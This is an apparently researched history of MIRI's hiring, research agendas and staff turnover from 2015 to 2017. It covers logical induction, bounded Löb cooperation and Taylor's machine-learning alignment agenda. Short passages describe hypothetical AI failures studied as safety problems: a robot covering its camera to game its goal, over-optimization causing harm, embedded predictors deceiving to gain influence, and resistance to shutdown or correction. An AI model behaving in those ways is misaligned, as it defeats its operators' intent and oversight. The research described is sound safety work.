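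MIRI kept the tiers in 2016. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* lists a "basic" target of $750,000, with growth and stretch targets above it. The basic target was more than the record-breaking summer 2015 drive had raised.

### Whether talent or money was the limit

Five weeks before the drive began, Soares had told questioners, "Right now we're talent-constrained", but added that MIRI would quite likely be short of money again by the end of the year. At the time, MIRI had a reserve and too few researchers to spend it on. But Taylor was about to start, another researcher or two were far along in the hiring process, and the summer's workshops and course would produce more candidates. If he hired a handful of them, the reserve would start to look small, so MIRI asked for half a million dollars while it was still short of people.

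MIRI had been spending about $1 million a year. If it held a year's spending in reserve and then hired five researchers at $100,000 each, its annual costs would rise to about $1.5 million and the reserve would last about eight months. Soares's warning on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI "will soon be unable to hire more researchers" makes sense given MIRI's rule of keeping a year's money in reserve, but an organization willing to accept an eight-month reserve could have made the hires. Soares also had some credibility on the subject, because he said that in 2014 MIRI had directed a number of donors to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which needed money more.

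Donors prevented the predicted shortage from arriving by the end of 2015. MIRI began 2016 with a twelve-month runway and six researchers on its core team. It had had enough money for about ten since the end of August, so a lack of money probably did not keep the team at six for the rest of 2015. But four months is a short time to find four more mathematicians, and the forum version of the plan had allowed a year. Some of the new money also went to researchers outside the core team, since MIRI began paying its research associates after the summer drive.

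In the first half of 2016 MIRI put less effort into growth so that it could train the people it had just hired. By then its growth was also limited by how many newcomers a small group of researchers could take on at once, a limit Soares had not mentioned in June 2015.

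## The mathematicians hired in 2015 and how they were found

MIRI began 2015 with three researchers and ended it with six. Patrick LaVictoire came first, in March. Jessica Taylor started in August and Andrew Critch a month later, and Scott Garrabrant arrived in December. Soares left research in June to become director, so only Yudkowsky and Fallenstein remained from the earlier team. The four newcomers were research fellows, MIRI's title for full-time permanent researchers. As far as the record shows, all four had some tie to MIRI or a closely related group before they got an offer.

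### The four new fellows

LaVictoire had a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, and had worked on applied machine learning and data science at Quixey. He already knew MIRI's problems well, having been the lead author of a 2014 paper on programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other, one of MIRI's favorite subjects in decision theory. After he joined, he and others studied how such programs should bargain and divide the gains from a trade. He also wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem for people new to MIRI's work. Soares gave him much of the credit for how smoothly that summer's workshops ran.

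Taylor had recently earned a master's degree from Stanford and had studied probabilistic programming and machine learning. She had been working with MIRI in her spare time for many months. She wrote a paper on "reflective oracles" with Fallenstein and Paul Christiano. The usual mathematics runs into paradoxes when two equally powerful agents each have to predict the other. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about such agents without contradiction. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then used reflective oracles to solve an old problem in game theory, which was whether players who are learning about one another can start from beliefs that allow for what the others will actually do. By 2016 Taylor was leading her own machine learning research program.

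Critch also had a Berkeley doctorate in mathematics, on applications of algebraic geometry to machine-learning models. He had been an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital. He had also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, the nonprofit that took over the institute's rationality training, so he must have known MIRI's staff for years. Soares praised his knack for explaining complex ideas and hoped his enthusiasm would help interest AI researchers in the work. Critch soon took on some of this outreach, leading a seminar on long-term AI safety during the staff's week in Britain, as MIRI reported in a December newsletter published by the Future of Life Institute (2015). His own research that year was on Löb's theorem.

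Garrabrant was the only one of the four who was still a student. He was finishing a mathematics doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he applied theoretical computer science to enumerative combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. At MIRI he worked on logical uncertainty.

All four had trained at universities in California. Three were mathematicians, and only Taylor had studied machine learning as her main subject, although Critch and LaVictoire had worked with it.

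### From study group to job offer

In 2015, MIRI recruited through a series of increasingly demanding activities, rather than a single hiring process, and watched who did well. Malo Bourgon gives the numbers in his review of the year.

The easiest way to get involved was to attend a MIRIx event, a meeting of a local group that studied MIRI's research problems with some support from the institute. Participants did not need an invitation to Berkeley or have to give up a job. MIRI sponsored 36 of these events in 2015.

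Someone with an idea could then publish it on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public website for AI alignment research that MIRI launched that year. MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts there in 2015. A post could be much rougher than a journal article, and other people who knew the problem could reply. The forum also let MIRI see who kept producing results without being paid.

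MIRI held six in-person workshops that summer on different technical problems. They did not always require much background. One participant wrote in the comments to Soares's June question session that he was attending the decision theory workshop without really knowing formal logic, and that this had not been much of a barrier. The Summer Fellows Program was for people who wanted to gain the skills for this research, so the staff could see how quickly a participant learned.

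Until 2015, people who liked MIRI's work but lived elsewhere could become research associates, usually without pay. After the summer fundraiser, MIRI began paying its associates and asked them to spend significant time on its projects while remaining at other institutions. Bourgon names seven who made significant contributions that year: Stuart Armstrong, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar, Kaj Sotala and Garrabrant, before he joined full-time. Kosoy developed a separate approach to logical uncertainty, and Kumar worked with Fallenstein on systems that trust their successors.

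Some associates later became fellows. Demski accepted a fellowship in 2016 on condition that he first finish his doctorate, according to MIRI's *September 2016 newsletter* (2016). MIRI also took on three interns in 2015, two of whom polished and consolidated old results that the researchers had not written up.

Few people went through all of these stages, and the order varied. Soares had attended one workshop before MIRI made him an offer. Taylor accepted her job before the Summer Fellows Program started. The stages gave MIRI several chances to see a person work on its actual problems, which is better evidence than an interview, and gave the candidate the same chance to judge MIRI.

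### The offer to Mihály Bárász

Bourgon credits the summer's workshops and the fellows program with leading to job offers for Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász. In its 31 August announcement, MIRI described Bárász as a former Google engineer with a master's degree in mathematics from Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest and a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He was to start that autumn.

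In December MIRI added a note that Bárász had deferred the fellowship and would come in 2016. Bourgon's review of the year said only that he planned to join "at a future date", and in October 2016 Bourgon still listed him as one of two fellows who had signed on. The following March MIRI (2017) announced two other researchers and called them the start of its first wave of new research fellowships since 2015, so Bárász had still not started a year and a half after MIRI announced him. The headcount that month is consistent with this. MIRI had seven fellows and assistant fellows, who were the six from the end of 2015 plus Ryan Carey, an assistant fellow who had joined in 2016. The notices give no reason for the delay, and it is unclear whether Bárász came later.

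MIRI had already known Bárász for almost three years by the summer events of 2015. He had been at its first workshop in 2012 and was the lead author of an earlier paper on cooperation between programs. The events may well have led him to accept a job, or led MIRI to offer one. Of the two people who received offers, only Garrabrant seems to have been new to the institute, and he was the only one who started.

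### Garrabrant's first year

Garrabrant's first recorded contribution in 2015 was an informal conjecture that he proposed at that year's first workshop. It concerned how an agent might use the lengths of mathematical proofs to work out what would happen if it acted differently. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat showed that the conjecture was false, and then that a revised version was false too. MIRI eventually rejected this approach to the problem.

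It does not seem to have hurt his prospects. He went on to the Summer Fellows Program, where Soares thought him one of the most impressive participants, and kept posting new technical results on the forum. MIRI announced his hiring at the end of August, before he had finished his doctorate. His paid work as an associate was probably more a way to start early than a test he had to pass, since the paid associate positions began only after the fundraiser.

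That autumn Garrabrant and five co-authors, including Demski, finished a paper on logical uncertainty. Over the winter MIRI's researchers split the problem in two: how to make a reasoner's odds consistent with known logical relations, and how to make them fit observed patterns. They found an algorithm for each half, but it seemed that a reasoner could not use both.

Garrabrant then found a way to do both at once. According to Bourgon, Garrabrant thought of it on his walk to work. He published it with Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor in September 2016, nine months after starting as a fellow. Three of the four people MIRI had hired in 2015 co-wrote the paper.

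### Prices on unproved sentences

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, begin by explaining why ordinary probability theory cannot handle the problem. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B).

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. A reasoner who obeys the law must then be at least as sure of this as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated the digit.

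The usual defense of that law is a gambling argument called a Dutch book. If your odds break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer you bets that you will accept but that together are certain to lose you money. But a bookmaker can also do this if he knows one theorem that you don't, so only someone who knew every theorem would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues set a weaker standard, under which a bookmaker may win some money from the reasoner but should not be able to keep winning forever with a method that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time.

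To make this precise, they imagine a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which she will both buy and sell the share. She posts new prices every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. The traders are programs that read the prices and place orders.

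Suppose another program prints a single digit but takes a very long time to run. The reasoner prices "it prints 3" at 60 cents and "it prints 7" at 70 cents. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.30. At most one of the sentences is true, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 30 cents, without knowing what the program prints. One such mistake costs the reasoner little, but if she keeps repeating it with new programs, the trader's winnings have no limit. She therefore has to learn to keep the two prices from adding up to more than $1 long before anyone can run the programs.

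The trader may also risk only a limited amount. Until the theorem prover shows that the two sentences cannot both be true, the trader has to allow for both shares paying. It would then owe $2 after collecting $1.30, a loss of 70 cents. A trader that sold a thousand pairs on the first day would have $700 at risk, and one that sold more pairs every day might have no limit on its possible losses. A careful trader sells one pair and waits for the proof before selling another. It never has more than 70 cents at risk, and its winnings still grow without limit.

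The general definition follows the same pattern. On day n, the theorem prover has a list of proved sentences D_n. To value a trader's holdings, consider every way of labeling sentences true or false that fits D_n and the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if the values it could have, over all days and all such labelings, have a floor but no ceiling. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices

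P_1, P_2, P_3, …

that no efficiently computable trader exploits. "Efficiently computable" means that the time a trader takes to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Most of what we want from a good reasoner follows from this definition, because a trader can make money from each kind of persistent bad reasoning. If the reasoner always priced "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling such shares in careful amounts. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader would pay out on about a tenth of the shares and make an average of 20 cents a share. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. A reasoner that meets the definition satisfies both the requirement about logical relations and the one about patterns, which MIRI's earlier algorithms could meet only separately.

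In a shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) use a similar argument to show that the reasoner's price for each sentence must eventually settle. If the price swung up and down forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying whenever it was low and selling whenever it was high.

### How to build such a market

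It is not obvious that such prices exist, because the reasoner has to withstand every efficient trader, including ones nobody has thought of. The construction uses the traders to set the prices. For any single trader, there are prices that match its own estimates, and at those prices it does not trade. Garrabrant and colleagues list all the traders and combine them into one "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day. Every day the reasoner looks for prices that this supertrader cannot profit from.

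Sentences about the market itself could ruin this. One example is a sentence that means "I am true if and only if my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the share pays $1, so traders should buy it. If the price is 50 cents or more, the share pays nothing, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no price at which the market could settle.

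The paper therefore requires a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders have access to prices only at limited precision. This condition lets a logical inductor hold reasonable beliefs about its own beliefs without running into the paradoxes of self-reference.

It also helped with Vingean reflection. Löb's theorem rules out full trust in a successor that reasons the same way, but a logical inductor can have a weaker kind of trust. It comes to believe that if its future self is confident of a claim, the claim is probably true. MIRI had planned to put less effort into this problem in 2016 because it had seen no major advance for years, and had predicted only limited progress. In its review of 2016, MIRI (2017) called the year's progress "modest-to-strong".

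### How much the result achieved

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and their algorithm has the first twelve. They designed it for only two of these, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that traders cannot exploit them, and the other ten followed. This is the best argument that they found the right definition, because the laws of probability follow from the rule against Dutch books in a similar way.

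One of the missing properties is that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a general law should eventually become certain of it. Other researchers had already proved that no computable method can combine this property with some of those the algorithm has. The algorithm also has practical gaps. It wastes computing time, it does not decide which questions deserve thought, and most of its guarantees apply only in the very long run. The paper calls it "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account".

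Soares was also cautious about the importance of logical induction. In June 2015 he had said that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any one of MIRI's main problems within five years. By October 2016 he thought logical induction counted as progress on two of them, perhaps three. But he said the result had hardly changed his plans, because he had already assumed that MIRI could solve problems like this. He called it a step toward understanding good reasoning and "not terribly useful in isolation".

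MIRI (2016) expected the paper to have a fairly small audience. One researcher at that October session thought the people most likely to enjoy it were those who already liked AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. The researcher gave a 70% chance that, among machine-learning researchers who found AIXI useful and spent a couple of hours on the new theory, at least 40% would find it at least a third as interesting as AIXI. At the same session, Rob Bensinger reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the paper important, but that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had not been impressed by the preliminary results behind it.

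### Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem

Critch's main result of 2015 concerns programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they can prove that their opponent will. The original argument from Löb's theorem assumes that the programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. MIRI's researchers thought that programs with limited time would behave the same way, but they had not proved it.

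In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limits each program to proofs of at most k characters. A program that finds no proof within the limit betrays its opponent. If k is large enough, two such programs both find a proof and cooperate. It might seem that both would instead reach the limit and betray each other, since nothing would lead either to go first. Critch writes that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

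The reason is a new version of Löb's theorem. Roughly, let p(k) be a statement that depends on a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough. Suppose that a formal system can prove, for every k,

"if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true".

Then the system can prove p(k) itself for every k above some threshold. For the two programs, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate when their limit is k.

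Earlier researchers had found a simpler way for programs to cooperate, in which each program checks whether its opponent's code is identical to its own. But one extra comment, or a version in another programming language, is enough to make these programs betray each other. Critch's programs can cooperate with many different opponents, as long as those opponents also cooperate when they can prove that the other side will. They never cooperate with an opponent that betrays them.

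Critch built on the two earlier papers by Bárász and LaVictoire, which had shown a similar result for idealized programs that no computer could run. People outside MIRI have since taken up the theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes changing the logic so that Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle, and describes this approach as a complement to Critch's work. Whether agents that use the new logics would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is an open question.

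### What MIRI looked for, and who it missed

In October 2016 someone asked MIRI to describe its ideal researcher. Taylor said it was someone who could think about a thorny philosophical problem and state part of it mathematically. Her example was logical uncertainty, where researchers had begun with a vague question about how to reason about unproved statements, turned it into a list of requirements, proved that some combinations were impossible, and then met many of the requirements at once. Soares agreed, and added that the ideal researcher would have their own view of how to solve the whole alignment problem and would choose their work accordingly. Bourgon also wanted people who could write well and quickly.

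Another questioner asked whether MIRI had considered hiring a more senior mathematician to supervise the others. MIRI had, but decided against it because a lack of supervision did not seem to be slowing the research. It wanted people with the right intuitions for turning informal problems into mathematics, and had not found that such people tended to be senior. MIRI said it would gladly hire senior mathematicians who wanted to work on its problems.

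This is a reasonable answer, and the work of 2016 partly supports it. Garrabrant had barely finished his doctorate when he produced what MIRI considered its largest advance on logical uncertainty. But a senior mathematician could have done more than supervise. MIRI wanted academics to take its problems seriously, and someone with an established reputation and many former students would have known people MIRI couldn't reach.

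MIRI's recruiting depended on mathematicians who already knew about its research problems and cared enough to spend free time on them in study groups or on the forum. One person who questioned Soares in 2015 assumed that much of the recruiting came through LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online novel. The circle was small. The first workshop, in 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Bárász and a researcher named Marcello. MIRI offered Bárász a job in 2015 and hired Marcello in 2017.

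This method had advantages for a very small institute. People who have worked on a problem for months without pay are unlikely to lose interest once they have a salary, and MIRI was too small to absorb many bad hires. It also could not match the pay or prestige a good mathematician could find elsewhere, so it needed people who cared about the problem for its own sake. MIRI knew that the method had limits. Its plan for raising $1.5 million in the summer of 2015 included a recruiter to look for mathematicians around the world, but donors did not give enough to pay for one.

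Hiring from a narrow circle can also lead researchers to choose people who share their assumptions. The people who judged a candidate's work were mostly those who had written the research agenda, and a talented mathematician who thought the agenda was misguided would probably not have come to a second workshop. Taylor soon started a different line of research, which is evidence that MIRI did not simply hire people who agreed with it. Soares welcomed this as a natural result of hiring people with their own perspectives. But Taylor had worked with MIRI for months before she joined, so even the new direction came from someone already in its circle.

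Some public criticism of MIRI's recruiting is about a later workshop. In a discussion on LessWrong, a rejected applicant named Arthur asked what the point of inviting him was if he then failed the test, and suggested that it would have been cheaper to wait for the result before deciding whether to invite him. Someone who had dealt with his application replied that he had expected Arthur to do well on a two-day trial project, which Arthur did, and that Arthur had misinterpreted several of the people he described. Arthur did not complain about the money, and said that two hours of the trial paid more than a day's work on a French doctorate.

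## The machine-learning group and the turnover of 2017

Jessica Taylor had been at MIRI for nine months when she started its second research program. In a post that MIRI (2016) published on 4 May 2016, she wrote that she, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch would spend most of their time on the new program for at least a year. All three had joined in 2015 and made up half of the core team. The rest would continue with agent foundations, the older plan to work out how an idealized agent should reason and decide.

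The paper describing the new agenda came out on 27 July. In the accompanying announcement, *New paper* (2016), MIRI committed about half its time to the new work. Within a year MIRI had cut the program back, and two of the three people who started it had left.

### What the agenda asked

Taylor's agenda is based on a guess about how people will build advanced AI, whereas agent foundations research relies on few assumptions about it. In slides for an August 2016 workshop, MIRI assumed that future systems might be much like the machine learning of the time, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, might arrive within 20 years. It also assumed that researchers could usefully study "task-directed" AI, which does particular jobs for people instead of pursuing a broad goal of its own. A commenter on *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* described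 this as planning for a pessimistic case in which little time is left and AI is no more principled than deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks.

In machine learning, programmers choose an objective, which is a way of scoring a program's behavior, instead of writing out the rules it follows. The program then adjusts itself until it scores well. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys eight areas of research on how to keep such systems working in their operators' interests as they become more intelligent and autonomous. The two main challenges it identifies are choosing the right objective and building a system that does no serious damage when the objective is slightly wrong.

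Some of the areas concern what the system learns. For instance, its training examples may fit several different tasks, and a safe system would detect this and ask a person which one they meant. Its goal should also concern the state of the world and not only its sensor readings, since a cleaning robot whose goal is to see no dirt could cover its own camera. Another area is supervision, or how a person can judge work that the system understands better than they do.

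Research on *mild optimization* looks for ways to get a system to do a job well without optimizing too hard. Suppose a company uses a program to choose a factory's production plan, scoring each plan by predicted output but not by the risk of fire. A program that searches all possible plans for the highest score may well choose one that runs the machines until they burn, because ignoring the danger makes an extreme score easier to reach. The company could add a penalty for fires, but that would not account for anything else it had forgotten to include in the score.

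Taylor had proposed a design that she called a quantilizer. It starts from a source of ordinary plans, such as the ones a human engineer might suggest. It ranks these by score, keeps the top tenth, and picks one of them at random. Say that one in 10,000 of the engineer's plans would be disastrous. In the worst case, every disastrous plan scores well enough to be in the top tenth, and their share of it is

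(1/10,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/1,000.

The program is therefore at most ten times as dangerous as the engineer, however wrong the score is. More generally, a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If the ordinary plans do harm C on average, the quantilizer does at most

C/q

on average. Nobody has to know what is wrong with the score for this to hold.

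A smaller q gives better plans but a weaker guarantee, and as q approaches zero the guarantee becomes useless. Small risks also add up over many choices. A program that makes a thousand independent choices, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The program also can't choose a plan that no engineer would ever suggest, although such plans are much of the reason for wanting a very capable AI. Because of these limits, mild optimization was still on a list of open problems.

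The example also shows how theoretical the group's work was. Despite the agenda's name, its stated goal was to develop formal models and theoretical tools that would later help with machine-learning systems, so a mathematician could move to it from agent foundations without retraining.

### Who worked on it

Soares named the people who would work on each agenda in August, when MIRI (2016) published its plans for the next year. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch would work on the new agenda with Ryan Carey, who was about to join, and Stuart Armstrong, a research associate at Oxford. Benya Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would work on the older problems. Yudkowsky and Soares planned to divide their time between research and writing.

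Carey, a data scientist who had already been collaborating with the group, started in September 2016 as an assistant research fellow. This was a junior post lasting one or two years, which MIRI compared to a postdoctoral position. He helped Taylor write up results, including one on learning systems that detect bias in their feedback. He also set up tools in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, for a project with LaVictoire. Malo Bourgon was pleased with the arrangement and expected to hire more assistants.

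The split was nominally even, but the older agenda took up some of the new group's time. Taylor and Critch helped write the logical induction paper that came out in September, and Critch then gave talks about it at Princeton, Harvard and MIT. He also worked on decision theory, which is part of agent foundations, developing a method by which negotiators who disagree about the facts can still settle on a policy.

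Soares had also hoped that the agenda would draw machine-learning researchers into alignment. That same summer, researchers at Google and OpenAI gave them another way into the field by publishing their own list of problems, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the staff responded by spending less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on working closely with people they already knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. This was good for the field, but it gave MIRI less reason to run its own machine-learning program.

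### MIRI's verdict on 2016

Early in 2016 Soares privately predicted how much progress MIRI would make on each of its problems. Bourgon published the results in March 2017, and the April strategy update added predictions for 2017. Most of the new agenda came under *error tolerance*, which means designing systems so that their makers can survive and correct their own mistakes, and *value specification*, which means telling a system what people actually want.

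| Problem | Predicted for 2016 | MIRI's verdict on 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Sizable | Sizable | Weak to modest |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Limited | Modest to strong | Limited |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited | Limited |
| Value specification | Modest | Weak to modest | Limited |

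Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent. "Limited" is the lowest grade and "sizable" the highest. MIRI was grading its own work, so the grades are a weak measure of quality, but it had little reason to invent a disappointing result. Both areas that the new group had taken on fell short of the prediction, while none of the older problems did.

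Bourgon gave two explanations. The investigations were still very preliminary, and the staff had done less research than planned in the second half of the year because they spent so much time writing up results and proposals. Soares had already called this one of the year's main mistakes, and MIRI planned to spend less time on papers in 2017.

Time spent writing explains only part of the gap, since logical induction also took a great deal of writing up and progress on the older problems still met or beat expectations. The age of the agenda probably matters more. Garrabrant was building on years of work on logical uncertainty, while Taylor's group had to decide what a solution to its problems would look like. The group also had only three full-time researchers for most of the year, two of whom spent part of their time on logical induction.

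The group produced some results. Taylor and Carey posted work on online learning, in which a system keeps learning while people use it. Taylor also analyzed how errors might spread through a group of humans who consult one another. A paper identified two problems with one version of "utility indifference", the idea of making an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. The staff criticized Dylan Hadfield-Menell's proposal to make an AI accept correction by keeping it uncertain about what people want. MIRI also ran three workshops on the agenda. Bourgon wrote that it "remains to be seen how tractable" the problems were.

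The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had awarded MIRI $75,000 to study corrigibility, an AI's tendency to let people correct it, with Stuart Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. MIRI could not fill the position in time, and the partners cancelled the project before it started. Russell soon received a large grant to start an institute for such questions, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and MIRI now had a well-funded neighbor looking for the same kind of researcher.

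### A change of plan in the spring

In its strategy update of 30 April 2017, MIRI reported that its senior staff thought AGI was moderately more likely to arrive by 2035 than they had a year or two before. They still gave a medium-to-high probability to it not arriving by then. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, had gone from losing to the weakest human professionals at the board game Go to beating the best within a few months. MIRI's staff took this to mean that there were surprisingly few obstacles to scaling up existing methods.

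This seems like an argument for Taylor's agenda, which MIRI had designed for that case. If AGI comes soon, it will probably resemble today's machine learning, a point also made in the update. But Soares predicted only limited progress, the lowest grade, in both of the agenda's main areas in 2017. He wrote that prediction on 21 March, months before MIRI announced that anyone was leaving.

The predictions may have been low for two reasons. They covered only work that MIRI intended to publish, and MIRI was about to start some exploratory research that it would keep private. They also accounted for how many hours staff would spend on each area, which suggests that MIRI planned few hours of public work on the agenda.

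Taylor's interests had moved as well. By April she was working with Garrabrant and the newly hired Sam Eisenstat on a problem with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. Some of those programs might contain agents with goals of their own. Such an agent could predict accurately for a long time to gain influence, then give a false prediction when doing so would serve its goals. The three were looking for methods of induction that would avoid this. MIRI thought the work fitted none of its categories well but was closest to naturalized induction, one of the older problems. The leader of the machine-learning agenda was already spending part of her time on other work, although MIRI's *June 2017 Newsletter* (2017) also lists a post she wrote about the agenda.

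### The announcement of 4 July 2017

MIRI told supporters about the turnover in a post called "Updates to the research team, and a major donation". LaVictoire and Taylor had left, and Critch was on leave. According to Timelines Wiki's summary of the post, MIRI decided to scale back the machine-learning agenda because of these absences.

Three weeks later, in MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the staff described the change more mildly, writing that their research priorities had "shifted somewhat", reflecting four arrivals as well as two departures. Both accounts are plausible. MIRI had lost everyone who had started the program (Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch), and the group's only remaining full-time member was its junior one.

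The newcomers were also a poor match for the machine-learning agenda. Demski and Benson-Tilsen had worked on agent foundations as research associates. Eisenstat had studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo and had already refuted two of Garrabrant's conjectures. Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford mathematics graduate, had taken part in MIRI's first workshop in 2012 and had helped with early results on cooperation between programs and on self-modifying AI. Eisenstat and Herreshoff both came from Google, where Eisenstat had worked on the automatic design of neural networks and Herreshoff had spent five years as a software engineer. According to MIRI, though, they were interested in decision theory, logical uncertainty and the design of agents that reason about themselves. Asking them to take over Taylor's problems would have wasted much of what they already knew.

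The newsletter gives no reasons for LaVictoire's and Taylor's departures. The reason for Critch's leave is clearer, since according to MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018), he had been helping to launch CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. He then became CHAI's first research scientist and continued to advise MIRI. He had also spent 2016 on talks and seminars for academics, so the move looks like a continuation of that work.

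MIRI kept some interest in machine learning. That spring it had begun looking for software engineers to build and test safety ideas quickly, and it planned to try out candidates as interns first. By the end of the year, in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), it had placed most of Taylor's agenda under "robust delegation", the problem of handing a job to a system more capable than oneself and still getting what one wanted. In the same update, MIRI recalled that in 2015 it had hoped to run several research programs once it could support a larger team. It was now working toward this with new research directions alongside agent foundations.

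### Whether MIRI reached ten researchers

Since the summer of 2015 MIRI had wanted a core team of about ten. In March 2017 Bourgon counted seven fellows and assistant fellows and expected to reach ten within three or four months. The table lists everyone on the core team between January 2014 and December 2017.

| Researcher | Joined | What happened by December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2000 (founder) | Stayed |
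| Benya Fallenstein | March 2014 (announced) | On the team in March 2017; unclear afterwards |
| Nate Soares | March 2014 (announced) | Executive director from June 2015, with some research |
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | Left by 4 July 2017 |
| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | Left by 4 July 2017 |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | On leave by 4 July 2017 |
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | Stayed |
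| Ryan Carey (assistant fellow) | September 2016 | Working with Oxford researchers by the autumn of 2017; unclear whether still at MIRI |
| Sam Eisenstat | April 2017 | Stayed |
| Marcello Herreshoff | April 2017 | Stayed |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | By July 2017 | Stayed |
| Abram Demski | By July 2017 | Stayed |

Carey's position at MIRI in 2017 is unclear. According to MIRI's *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he took on a second affiliation that spring, with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. By the third quarter he was working on a project with Owain Evans at the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) in Oxford. He could have done both while still at MIRI.

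The team grew from six researchers at the end of 2015 to seven when Carey started, and to nine in April 2017, when Eisenstat and Herreshoff arrived. Demski and Benson-Tilsen would have brought it to eleven, fulfilling Bourgon's forecast on time, but the departures of LaVictoire and Taylor left it at nine. Critch was on leave, so at most eight were working.

By December the team had between six and eight working members, depending on whether Fallenstein and Carey are counted. The total reaches ten only with both of them, Critch (who was on leave), and Soares, whom MIRI did not include in its own figures. MIRI missed its goal of sustaining a team of ten, though the team may have had ten members for a few weeks in early summer if the last two arrivals overlapped with the departures.

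MIRI hired four full-time researchers in about four months in 2017, so recruiting was not the main problem that year. Hiring had been slower in 2016, when MIRI added only Carey and was still waiting for Demski and Mihály Bárász to start. The team was so small that the unlucky loss of three people in one summer undid most of a year's hiring.

At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff over the next two years (*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*). The following summer, it announced two more research hires and what it called its biggest hiring push so far (MIRI 2018). In December 2019, MIRI claimed to have doubled its research team in two years. Even from the lowest count for December 2017, that would mean about twelve people, so MIRI probably did pass ten in the end, though with a different group doing different research. The doubled team may include engineers,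 whom the 2015 goal did not cover.

### Research that MIRI kept private

In the April update MIRI also announced that its new exploratory research would stay private at least until late 2017. It was unsure whether the results might help others build AGI faster, which would leave less time to make AGI safe. It also wanted to spare its researchers from weighing that danger every time they found something. Writing for outsiders took up their time as well, although MIRI acknowledged that the benefits of writing a paper often justified the time. MIRI had kept some work private before, but it now planned to keep more private and to decide in the autumn whether to publish some of it.

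The argument about researchers' attention is better than it may look, because a mathematician who has to decide whether each new idea is dangerous may start to avoid the interesting ones. If privacy is the default, they can follow an idea first and discuss publication later. The decision was also consistent with MIRI's regret about the time it had spent on papers in 2016.

But private research is harder to manage. Outsiders cannot find the mistakes in it, and donors have to trust the institute's own account of its progress. A researcher who leaves after a year of private work has little to show the next employer. MIRI was also trying to work more closely with other AI groups that year, and collaborating with people is difficult when they are not allowed to see the results. In November 2018, when the policy had already gone beyond the one-year experiment of 2017, Soares announced that MIRI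 would by default not disclose its results.

These are management's reasons, and the researchers may have seen the matter differently. In 2021, Taylor posted her own account of working at MIRI to LessWrong, where colleagues replied.

### What became of the staff

Critch stayed in the field. In 2023 he was a part-time research scientist at CHAI and spent most of his time running the company Encultured AI, according to SCAI's *Andrew CRITCH*, a profile for a conference on AI in Singapore. He also supported the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to MIRI and similar organizations.

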